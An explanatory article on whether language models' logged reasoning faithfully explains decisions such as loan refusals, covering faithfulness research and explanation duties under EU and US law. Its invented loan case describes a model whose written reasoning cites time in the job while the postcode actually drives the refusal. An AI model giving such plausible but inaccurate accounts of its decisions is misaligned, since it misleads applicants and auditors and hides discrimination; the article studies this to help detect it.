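# Explainability in AI decision systems, and whether logged reasoning is a faithful account of how a model decided

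## What a log records and what an explanation has to add

Explainability is the extent to which people can understand why an automated system produced a particular result. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, reviewed more than 110 methods of explaining language software and found that researchers use the word for quite different things. Their working definition is explaining, in terms that a particular audience can follow, why a model makes certain predictions.

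Banks, employers, public agencies and hospitals use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a benefit or a treatment. Many of these models generate a passage of reasoning before they answer, and many organisations keep that passage in a log, which is a stored record of what the system received, did and produced, in order. The log proves that the model generated the passage, but even a careful reading of the log can't show whether the passage names what actually led to a refusal. This matters when a refused applicant or an auditor asks for an explanation, because the passage is the obvious thing to hand over.

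### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model passes all the text so far through a stack of layers that do arithmetic on long lists of numbers, then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. After "The applicant started the current job eight months", nearly all the probability would fall on "ago". This process has no separate step for making a decision. The model outputs "refuse" because it was a likely continuation of all the text before it.

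Written reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought, comes out of the same loop. Developers train the model, or users instruct it, to generate some working before the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes text in which Claude restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. The answer then draws on that text.

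*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gain from writing out reasoning to the model's fixed depth. A model can chain only so many steps of inference in one pass through its layers, but the text it has already written works as external memory, so later passes can use an intermediate result. One study in the survey found a component of the model, an "iteration head", that does this in a counting task by using the earlier token "Step 4" to produce "Step 5". Similarly, a model assessing a loan can write that debt payments of 900 euros are 37.5 per cent of an income of 2,400 euros, then use that percentage when generating later tokens.

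So the written reasoning can shape the answer, but it is only one of the routes to it. When the model generates "refuse", the applicant's documents are still part of its input and can affect the output directly. Pan and colleagues distinguish explicit reasoning, which appears as text, from implicit reasoning, which happens in the model's numerical activations. They report that models reasoning implicitly often take shortcuts, using a surface association to get from question to answer without the steps between. Training a model to predict the next token does not by itself teach it to describe its own computation. Anthropic, introducing tests of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, conceded that there is no specific reason why the reported reasoning must match the real process.

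The reasoning text that a customer receives and logs may not be the model's own. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of its Claude models. A different model writes a summary, and recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, by default return an empty field with an encrypted copy that the customer cannot read. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of the models it hosts and supplies a summary to customers who ask for one. Google describes its "thought summaries" as synthesized versions of the raw thoughts. Raw reasoning is available from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* sets out a convention under which the response includes the raw text unless the request excludes it. An organisation that believes it logs its model's reasoning may therefore hold another model's summary of that reasoning, or no readable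 text.

### A pipeline and a refused loan

Most organisations build a pipeline, a chain of steps around the model that turns a case into a decision. One step fetches documents and another extracts facts from them. A template puts those facts into a prompt. The model may call tools, such as a lookup in a credit register, and fixed rules then convert its output into an outcome. Any of these steps can change the result. If the extraction step misreads a payslip, the decision may be wrong even if the model correctly assessed the facts it received, and an explanation of the model alone would miss the cause. *From Features to Actions* (2026) makes the related point that once a system retrieves documents, explaining an output also means tracing how the retrieved evidence influenced it.

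An invented case makes this concrete. A lender's pipeline fetches an applicant's documents, extracts the facts, asks a model to assess them and refuses the loan. Four facts reach the model:

- an income of 2,400 euros a month
- debt payments of 900 euros a month
- eight months in the current job
- the applicant's postcode

The written reasoning covers the budget, and the stated reason for refusal is that eight months is a short time in a job. The postcode does not appear in it. This example assumes that the lender runs an open-weight model and so has the raw text.

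The lender could store an event log, the written reasoning, or an explanation that someone writes afterwards. An explanation here is a statement of why a particular decision came out as it did, written for a person who will use it. The reasoning is usually one entry among many in the log, but it is worth considering separately because it helps answer different questions from the other entries.

| Question | Event log | Written reasoning | Explanation composed afterwards |
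|---|---|---|---|
| What did the pipeline read? | Yes: documents, extracted facts, full prompt | Only the facts that the text happens to mention | Only what its author took from the log |
| What text did the model generate? | Yes, if the model's supplier releases it | It is that text | No, at best a paraphrase |
| What would have changed the result? | No | It offers a claim, which nobody has tested | Yes, if its author tested it |

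The applicant cares about the last row, which neither of the first two columns supplies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) help explain why in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. They separate what happened in a run from what influenced the outcome and from what evidence supports it, and they grade each recorded link by how it came to exist. Some links are "instrumented", which means the software emitted them as it ran. For example, the log alone establishes that the prompt contained the postcode. Other links are "declared", which means the system reported them about itself, and Wang and colleagues rate these the weakest. "Refused because of the eight months" is a declared link. The model emitted this text, but it gives no direct view of the computation behind the refusal. A claim such as "with another postcode the model would have approved" is "inferred", and somebody has to establish it, typically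 by running the case again with the postcode changed or removed.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly limits its category for logged reasoning to what the system explicitly exposed while it ran.

Even a good explanation composed from the log leaves the question in the last row unanswered. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for composing one. The software breaks the user's goal into separate requirements, has a language model propose what the system did about each one and on what evidence, and discards any proposal that does not point to a specific entry in the record. A second call to the model then turns the remaining report into prose. On 12 runs of one type of agent, the reports matched about 90 per cent of the entries in a human annotator's reference version, under a strict rule that counted any slip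 in an entry as an error. When the same model filled in the whole report in one go, it matched under 8 per cent. The method therefore made the reports much more faithful to the record. Applied to the loan, however, a method like this could correctly report that the model gave the eight months as its ground, and point to the exact line where it did so, without adding any evidence that the eight months affected the decision.

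### Faithful, plausible, legible, justified

Most of the vocabulary for this problem predates reasoning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating two properties of an explanation: plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. Their example was a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

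Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test its faithfulness. A loan officer who reads "only eight months in the job" will probably agree because lenders do refuse people for that reason, but this agreement only shows that the explanation is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation.

Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation does not establish that the explanation is faithful. In one thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions, because the sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct answers, but the highlights would reflect nothing about how the model worked.

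They also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a kind of explanation is for a given model, task and range of cases. For the lender, that means asking about refusals of applicants like this one, and a result from mathematics problems would be a poor substitute.

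Legibility only requires that a person can read and follow the text. Written reasoning is usually legible, which is part of the problem, because its fluency can lead people to trust it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that the wording of a reasoning step only partly reveals how much the step mattered to the answer.

Justification concerns the decision itself. A refusal is justified if good grounds support it, whatever caused the model to produce it. Debt payments at 37.5 per cent of income might well be adequate grounds under the lender's policy, even if they played no part in the model's output. Conversely, the written reasoning might faithfully report that the short time in the job drove the refusal, while the lender's policy treats six months as enough. Wang and colleagues describe the same split in systems that use tools and stored memories,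 where a false memory can cause an action without giving any grounds for it.

Lenders have a particular reason to distinguish whether a decision is defensible from how the model reached it. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity or class, and a file that lists respectable grounds for refusal may hide that the model based the refusal on the postcode. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments, some of them on credit prediction, in which an unfaithful explanation could conceal a model's reliance on race or gender and lead users to think the model harmless. Whether such a refusal is lawful depends on the jurisdiction, but a lender can't tell whether it has a problem if it knows only that the decision was defensible.

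### One log, two causes

Suppose two lenders use different models, but their logs for this applicant are identical. Both logs are complete and contain no errors. They record the same documents, the same four extracted facts, the same prompts and the same written reasoning, including the sentence about eight months in the job.

An engineer at each lender now reruns the case with one fact altered, twenty times for each change because the output varies from run to run. At the first lender, changing eight months to five years turns nearly every refusal into an approval, and changing the postcode does nothing. At the second, five years in the job makes no difference, while a postcode from across town turns nearly every refusal into an approval. On the point that matters to the applicant, the written reasoning is faithful at the first lender and unfaithful at the second. An auditor with only the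 two logs could not tell which was which. (Real reruns are seldom this clean, since several facts may each be enough for a refusal.)

More detailed logging would not have helped the auditor. *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) describes a research system whose logging is about as detailed as it can be. Models play prosecutor, defence and judge through seven turns of argument to predict whether a young offender will be rearrested within three years. The system stores every public statement, every private strategy note, and each update to the judge's prediction and stated confidence. Even so, Chun, Elkins and Lee advise readers to treat the transcripts as plausible explanations, and they found that the models' stated confidence did not track accuracy. They also suggest that an auditor can learn from the transcripts which features influenced the outcome, which seems too generous. The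 transcripts show which features the models argued about, and in the loan case those would not include the postcode.

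## Finding out what explanation the law requires

The two lenders with identical logs could send their applicants identical letters, even though one refused because of a short time in the job and the other because of a postcode. Whether the second lender's letter breaks the law depends on where the applicant lives, how much of the decision a person made, and how accurate the relevant law requires an explanation to be. Anyone building such a system should find out early whether the law requires accuracy, because that takes evidence about the model, while clarity is mostly a matter of drafting.

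### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

In the European Union the main duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

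Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to the information they need to do that. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision and tell them its significance and envisaged consequences.

The leading case on what "meaningful information about the logic" means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the credit company, rather than the phone operator, to disclose this information. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret,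 and lost in 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in the score. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so because it considered that the company had told CK enough, although the company had disclosed nothing more since the ruling.

CK sued again. The administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert, who concluded that the company had to provide:

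- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the answer. The Vienna court had reason to want this check because it saw clear indications that the company's information was untrue (paragraph 27). The information and score that CK received showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had treated CK as not creditworthy, even for 10 euros a month.

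The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data (paragraph 58). The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient (paragraph 59). The controller must explain the operations even when they are complex.

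This rules out two responses that the lender in the earlier example might give to an applicant's request. Sending the full log would not meet the requirement even if every entry were correct, because it would amount to a detailed description of every step. Sending the short, readable reason from the model's written reasoning would not meet it if the model had not applied that reason.

The Court also suggested a form that an explanation might take. In a profiling case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). The Court offered this as one possibility among others and left the finding to the national court. This kind of explanation suits language models well, because a lender can establish a statement such as "with five years in the job, the system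 would have approved the loan" by rerunning the case with that change, without access to the model's raw reasoning.

The court also addressed the mismatch between CK's two results. If the problem was that the company had never given CK the profile it produced for the phone operator, CK could obtain that profile through the right of access to personal data (paragraph 64). The company also had to explain how it had reached the "actual" result, as distinct from the more favourable one it had communicated (paragraph 65). An organisation could easily repeat this fault with language models. If a lender's model refuses a loan and the lender asks a second model to write reasons from the applicant's file, the second model may give a sensible account of a procedure that the first did not use.

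The Vienna court had also asked whether the explanation must be detailed enough for the person to check its accuracy. The Court addressed checking only for the underlying personal data, which people can obtain under the general right of access (paragraph 63). It did not adopt the expert's list. So a controller must give a true explanation, but the recipient may have no practical way to check it.

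Authorities and courts are better placed to check. If a controller believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case (paragraphs 74 to 76). The Court held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

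The judgment concerned a credit score calculated with a formula, so the Court did not have to consider what "principles" a language model applies. A lender might point to the credit policy in its prompt or to the written reasoning, but both would be the same for the two lenders with identical logs. If "actually applied" has its ordinary meaning, a lender needs evidence of what affected the result.

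### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right to an explanation is firmest for decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender whose loan officer reads the model's assessment and then decides may argue that the right doesn't apply. The EU's AI Act has a newer right without that limit, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It covers decisions that a deployer (an organisation using an AI system) takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the deployer must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

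The right covers systems in Annex III of the Act, except those used as safety components in critical infrastructure. A marked-up text of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current list. It includes systems for:

- evaluating creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud
- recruiting people, and deciding on promotion or dismissal
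- judging eligibility for public benefits and services, including healthcare
- assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance
- triaging emergency patients

Medical devices appear in a different annex, so a diagnostic tool that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device falls outside Article 86.

Article 86 has no equivalent of "actually applied" to settle how accurate the explanation must be. A good log can establish the role of the system by showing which step used the model, what it recommended and who made the decision. "The main elements of the decision" is harder to interpret, because it could mean either the deployer's official grounds or the factors that produced the outcome. A loan officer who adopts a model's recommendation after reading that eight months is a short time in a job can honestly give that ground, even if the applicant's postcode drove the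 recommendation. An explanation limited to official grounds would then omit the postcode's influence, which is what the applicant most needs to know.

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents more than 40 national consumer groups, argues for the more demanding reading in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court derived the GDPR right from the purpose of the law and from fundamental rights, and BEUC contends that the same method works for Article 86. That argument is reasonable, but BEUC's further claim that the two laws use the same wording is weaker, since the GDPR refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and Article 86 to explanations of a system's role.

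Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, under its third paragraph. BEUC concludes in a footnote that where an explanation under the GDPR applies, Article 86 does not. But the phrase "only to the extent" suggests that Article 86 still covers whatever the GDPR leaves out. For a fully automated loan refusal, the GDPR and the "actually applied" standard would govern most or all of the explanation. Article 86 matters more when a person makes the final decision. It also does not apply to uses for which EU law, or national law that complies with it, makes exceptions to the right or restricts it.

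Article 13 of the Act requires the provider, the company that supplies a high-risk system, to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 13 doesn't entitle the refused applicant to anything, but a deployer that can't interpret the system's output will struggle to explain a decision based on it.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

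On the face of the amended Article 113, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The text, as Osborne Clarke reproduce it, keeps that date as the general starting date and postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for such systems (including Article 13) and the duties of providers and deployers, including those on logging. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and no exception names it.

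One can object to that conclusion because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. One reply is that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which the Omnibus did not postpone. However, Annex III describes the systems it lists as high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(2)".

The exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) is a harder problem. If a high-risk system was placed on the market or put into service before Chapter III's new application date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. The date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, so every such system in use in December 2026 counts as older. Read literally, the exemption means that Article 86 formally applies but binds almost nobody. Providers and deployers of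 systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

So in December 2026, it is risky for a claimant to rely on Article 86 or for a deployer to ignore it. A lender that makes fully automated decisions gains little from this uncertainty, because the GDPR already requires it to explain them, and the Omnibus did not change that. The wider legislative package includes proposals to amend the GDPR, but White & Case reported that these were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect.

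Official guidance could settle some of this. In January 2026 BEUC called for guidelines that would explain how Article 86 fits with the GDPR, encourage deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and require deployers who think they owe no explanation to give a reasoned refusal by a short, fixed deadline. BEUC also wants the explanation to give people the information they need to complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, for example that a system used biased data or lacked effective human oversight. That goes well beyond "the main elements of the decision" in Article 86.

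The European Commission has since published draft guidance on classifying high-risk systems. In August, Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, urged companies to study it. Classification determines which deployers Article 86 can apply to, but it does not settle what they must include in an explanation.

### Regulation B and the reasons for refusing credit

In US credit law, by contrast, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor to send an adverse action notice whether a person or a machine made the decision. The creditor must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. A post on BankersOnline quotes the rule as requiring the statement of reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal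 reasons. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official comments on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a creditor gives "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor using a scoring system must disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The comment's example is the age of the applicant's car. The creditor also must not leave out any principal reason.

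The comments set a much lower standard for intelligibility. A creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The comments set no fixed number of reasons, but advise that more than four are unlikely to help. If the lenders in the loan example were American, the one whose model responded to the eight months could give "length of employment" as an adequate reason, but the same reason would be inaccurate from the other lender, even if it looked sensible to the applicant.

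Many pipelines combine fixed rules with a model. Under the comments on combined systems, the reasons must come from the component that the applicant failed. If a rule automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, the creditor must disclose the bankruptcy. If the applicant passes a scoring stage but fails a later review, the reasons must come from the review, even if both stages looked at the same facts. If the score falls in a grey band and a review then leads to refusal, the reasons must come from both. A log can identify the component responsible, but if that component is a language model, the creditor still has to find out which factors affected its output.

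The comments on 9(b)(2) describe scoring systems, which assign points to factors, and judgmental systems, in which a person reviews the applicant's record. A language model resembles both without fitting either description. This could matter because the reasons given in a judgmental system must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". A lender might make the argument, which seems weak, that any adverse fact in the prompt could serve as a reason because its model reviewed everything there. The rule still requires the principal reasons, and a fact that made no difference to the refusal is hard to describe as one of them.

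Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, reach a similar conclusion for machine-learning models generally. They argue that both the text of the rules and the purposes of the legislation require the stated reasons to be faithful to the model's decision. They add that this requirement does not settle how to measure faithfulness, and show that any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

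Regulation B leaves some of the same freedom even for simple scores. The CFPB comments accept two methods of choosing reasons, among others. A creditor can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and then report the factors with the largest shortfalls. With invented numbers, the two methods can disagree:

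| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, applicants who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in job | 10 | 20 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Income | 12 | 18 | 6 | 30 | 18 |

The leading reason is time in the job when the applicant is compared with applicants who just passed, but income when the comparison is with all applicants. Both reasons accurately describe the score, relative to different groups. A language model that only outputs "refuse" assigns no points to individual factors, so a lender using one can't apply either method as written. However, the comments allow any other method that produces substantially similar results.

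### Which US guidance still stands

Older articles on AI and credit often rely on two circulars in which the bureau applied these rules to complex models. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. Circular 2022-03 dealt with notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that creditors could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms if those reasons did not accurately identify the grounds for refusal.

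Withdrawing a circular does not change the regulation it interprets, and the official comments still require accurate reasons. Much of the point about checklists also appears in the Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, ticking the closest listed factor is not enough if the creditor did not actually use it. For instance, a creditor that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

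The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) lists changes to disparate impact (liability for apparently neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group), special purpose credit programmes and deadlines for small business lending, but none to adverse action notices. These changes could affect whether a refusal based on postcode counts as discrimination, which is a separate question from whether the notice must report it.

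Compliance staff may also come across a "Circular 2026-03". Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau issued it on 5 May 2026 and that it requires lenders that use complex algorithms to give specific, accurate reasons. Liput runs a company that sells risk management tools to lenders, and the description closely resembles the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. A lender should find the document on the bureau's site before citing it, and until then can cite the regulation and its comments for the same duty.

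### Colorado and California

Colorado's new law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, extends well beyond credit. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it replaces a broader AI act from 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. Lowenstein Sandler quotes the statutory definition, which includes technology whose output is used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system outside the law.

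Under Colorado's AI act, as summarised by Particle News, an organisation that makes an adverse decision must give a plain-language explanation within 30 days. The person affected can also ask for corrections and human review, and the organisation must keep records for three years. Civil penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026).

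The act covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The state has now adopted the accompanying rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the rules extend to decisions about existing loans and set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

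California's privacy regulator finalised regulations on automated decision-making in September 2025. They give consumers the right to ask a business for a plain-language explanation of both the logic behind a significant automated decision and its outcome for them. The regulations gave businesses already using such technology until 1 January 2027 to comply.

### The duties compared

In the table below, a duty requires faithfulness if a clear explanation that names the wrong cause would breach it, and intelligibility if an accurate explanation that the recipient can't follow would breach it.

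| Duty | Who owes what to whom | Faithfulness | Intelligibility | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person: the procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Yes | Yes | In force |
| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Arguable | Yes | Applies on the face of the text since 2 August 2026, but may exempt systems already in use |
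| AI Act Article 13 | Provider to deployer: enough transparency to interpret the output | Indirectly | Yes, for a professional user | Postponed to 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| Regulation B, 9(b)(2) | Creditor to applicant: the specific principal reasons | Yes | Limited: no need to state how or why a factor counted | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Organisation using the tool to consumer: an explanation of an adverse decision | Unclear | Yes | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 |
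| California regulations | Business to consumer, on request: the logic and the outcome | Implied | Yes | Compliance date of 1 January 2027 for existing users |

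## Writing a requirement that can be tested, and choosing a design that can meet it

If a lender's contract with a software supplier requires only that "the system shall be explainable", nobody can test whether the system complies. One assessor might pass it after reading twenty refusal letters and finding them clear, while another might fail it after rerunning the same twenty cases and finding that the stated reasons had made no difference to the outcome. A testable requirement has to specify what the explanation is supposed to show about the decision, which cases this applies to and how often the explanation may be false.

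### NIST's four principles

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US measurement agency NIST, distinguishes several properties that the word "explainable" covers. The last column of this table applies the report's principles to the loan pipeline.

| Principle | NIST's meaning | A version the lender could test |
|---|---|---|
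| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or process | Every refusal in the log has a letter giving at least one reason |
| Meaningful | The intended recipients understand the explanation | After reading the letter, nine in ten people in a trial can state the reason for refusal |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output | When an engineer changes the facts named in the letter and reruns the case, the outcome changes |
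| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough | The pipeline passes every out-of-scope test case to a person, for example a self-employed applicant |

A system that gave "insufficient income" as the reason for every refusal would satisfy the first principle and probably the second, but not the third. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, so a supplier's figures for correct decisions are not evidence that its system's explanations are accurate.

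Some of the tests Phillips and colleagues describe for the second principle ask people to predict what a model would do if the input changed. Someone who reads a clear but false letter will predict wrongly, so when people fail, the lender can't tell whether the letter was confusing or untrue. It is safer to test comprehension by asking people what the letter means, and to test accuracy on the system itself. Phillips and colleagues found little work on evaluating knowledge limits, so the lender would have to design its own test for those.

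### What a measure of faithfulness has to specify

The accuracy row is the hardest to write because "correctly reflects" can mean several things. Shanklin and colleagues show that three choices fix a measure of faithfulness:

- which comparisons to make, such as the original case against the same case without the postcode
- how to assess the model's response to each comparison, such as by how far its score falls
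- how to combine the assessments into one result, usually by averaging them

They rewrote eight published measures in this form. Two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, start from a score s(x), which here is the probability that the model refuses case x. A lender whose model returns only text can estimate this from the share of refusals over many reruns. If R stands for the factors that the explanation names, then:

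- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A low figure is better for sufficiency because it means the named factors alone keep the score high. A high figure is better for comprehensiveness because it means the score falls without those factors. Each measure is a single comparison, so it needs no averaging.

The two can disagree about the same refusal. Suppose that factor A is the eight months in the job, B is the debt payments and C is the postcode, and that the engineer gets these invented scores:

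| Factors in the prompt | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 |
| B and C (without A) | 0.88 |
| A and B (without C) | 0.75 |
| A alone | 0.72 |
| C alone | 0.40 |

One candidate explanation names only A and the other names only C.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 |
| "C" | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 |

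The short time in the job ranks higher on sufficiency, and the postcode ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Neither ranking is wrong, because the measures test different claims. Sufficiency tests whether a factor was enough for a refusal, while comprehensiveness tests whether the refusal depended on it. The short time in the job comes close to producing the full score by itself, but B and C make up for it when it is missing. The postcode produces much less of the score alone, yet the score falls further without it.

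The result also depends on whether the test measures the score or the outcome. If the lender refuses every case above 0.50, removing only A or only C does not change the outcome, because A is enough for a refusal, and so are B and C together.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that more careful measurement can't settle such disagreements, because a bare list of factors can be read as more than one claim about the model. Whoever writes the requirement has to choose which claim is meant, and may be able to base that choice on how the explanation will be used.

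### How far adverse action notices narrow the choice

To show how, they examine a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing adverse action notices. The method starts with an approved reference profile and changes its factors one by one to the applicant's values. It records how much each change raises the score, then averages each factor's effect over every possible order of changes. The notice names the factors with the largest averages.

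The choice of reference depends partly on the purpose of the notice. A notice explains why the creditor refused the application rather than approved it, and should help the applicant see where it fell short. One of the methods in the official comments on Regulation B also compares applicants with those who only just passed. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval boundary. The bank's method allows this, although its published illustration uses a profile that would pass comfortably, at the 75th percentile of each factor. For the invented loan, the lender might compare the applicant's eight months in the job with the fourteen months of an applicant it barely accepted, rather than with ten years.

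Using a realistic reference value instead of deleting the fact also avoids giving the model an unusual input. If a loan file has no employment history, the model may react to the gap. Shanklin and colleagues note that such unusual inputs can affect the results of faithfulness tests.

They could not settle how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the score (measured in log-odds), but only when both are present. Missed payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's method splits the 4 points equally between the two joint factors, so a notice limited to two reasons lists missed payments and recent inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were a reporting error, the notice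 would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by their individual effects would not always solve the problem. When two adverse factors are present and either is enough to trigger the same penalty, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes it to neither. Shanklin and colleagues find nothing in the rules on notices that determines which of these approaches to use, and they leave the choice of assessment and aggregation to later work.

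### Whether the decision needs a black box

Some designs make the accuracy requirement much easier to meet than others.

| Design | What the organisation can explain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretable model decides | The whole calculation from facts to outcome | Specialist work, and perhaps some accuracy on complex data |
| A language model extracts facts and a fixed rule decides | The rule exactly, and the extraction by checking it against the documents | The rule ignores anything it has no field for |
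| A language model decides and engineers test the reasons from outside | How the outcome responds to the changes they tried | Thousands of reruns, repeated when the system changes |
| A person decides with a model's advice | The advice, and the grounds the person gives | Staff time, and a second decision process to explain |

An interpretable model has a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should use such models for high-stakes decisions rather than build a black box and explain it afterwards. An explanation that doesn't match the black box perfectly must be wrong somewhere, and one that did would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the black box.

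Close agreement with the model's outputs is not enough either. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. A second, simpler model could closely match its predictions by using race, which correlates with both, and an explanation based on that second model would wrongly give race as the reason. A simple imitation of the lender's model could instead leave out the postcode, even though the lender's model uses it.

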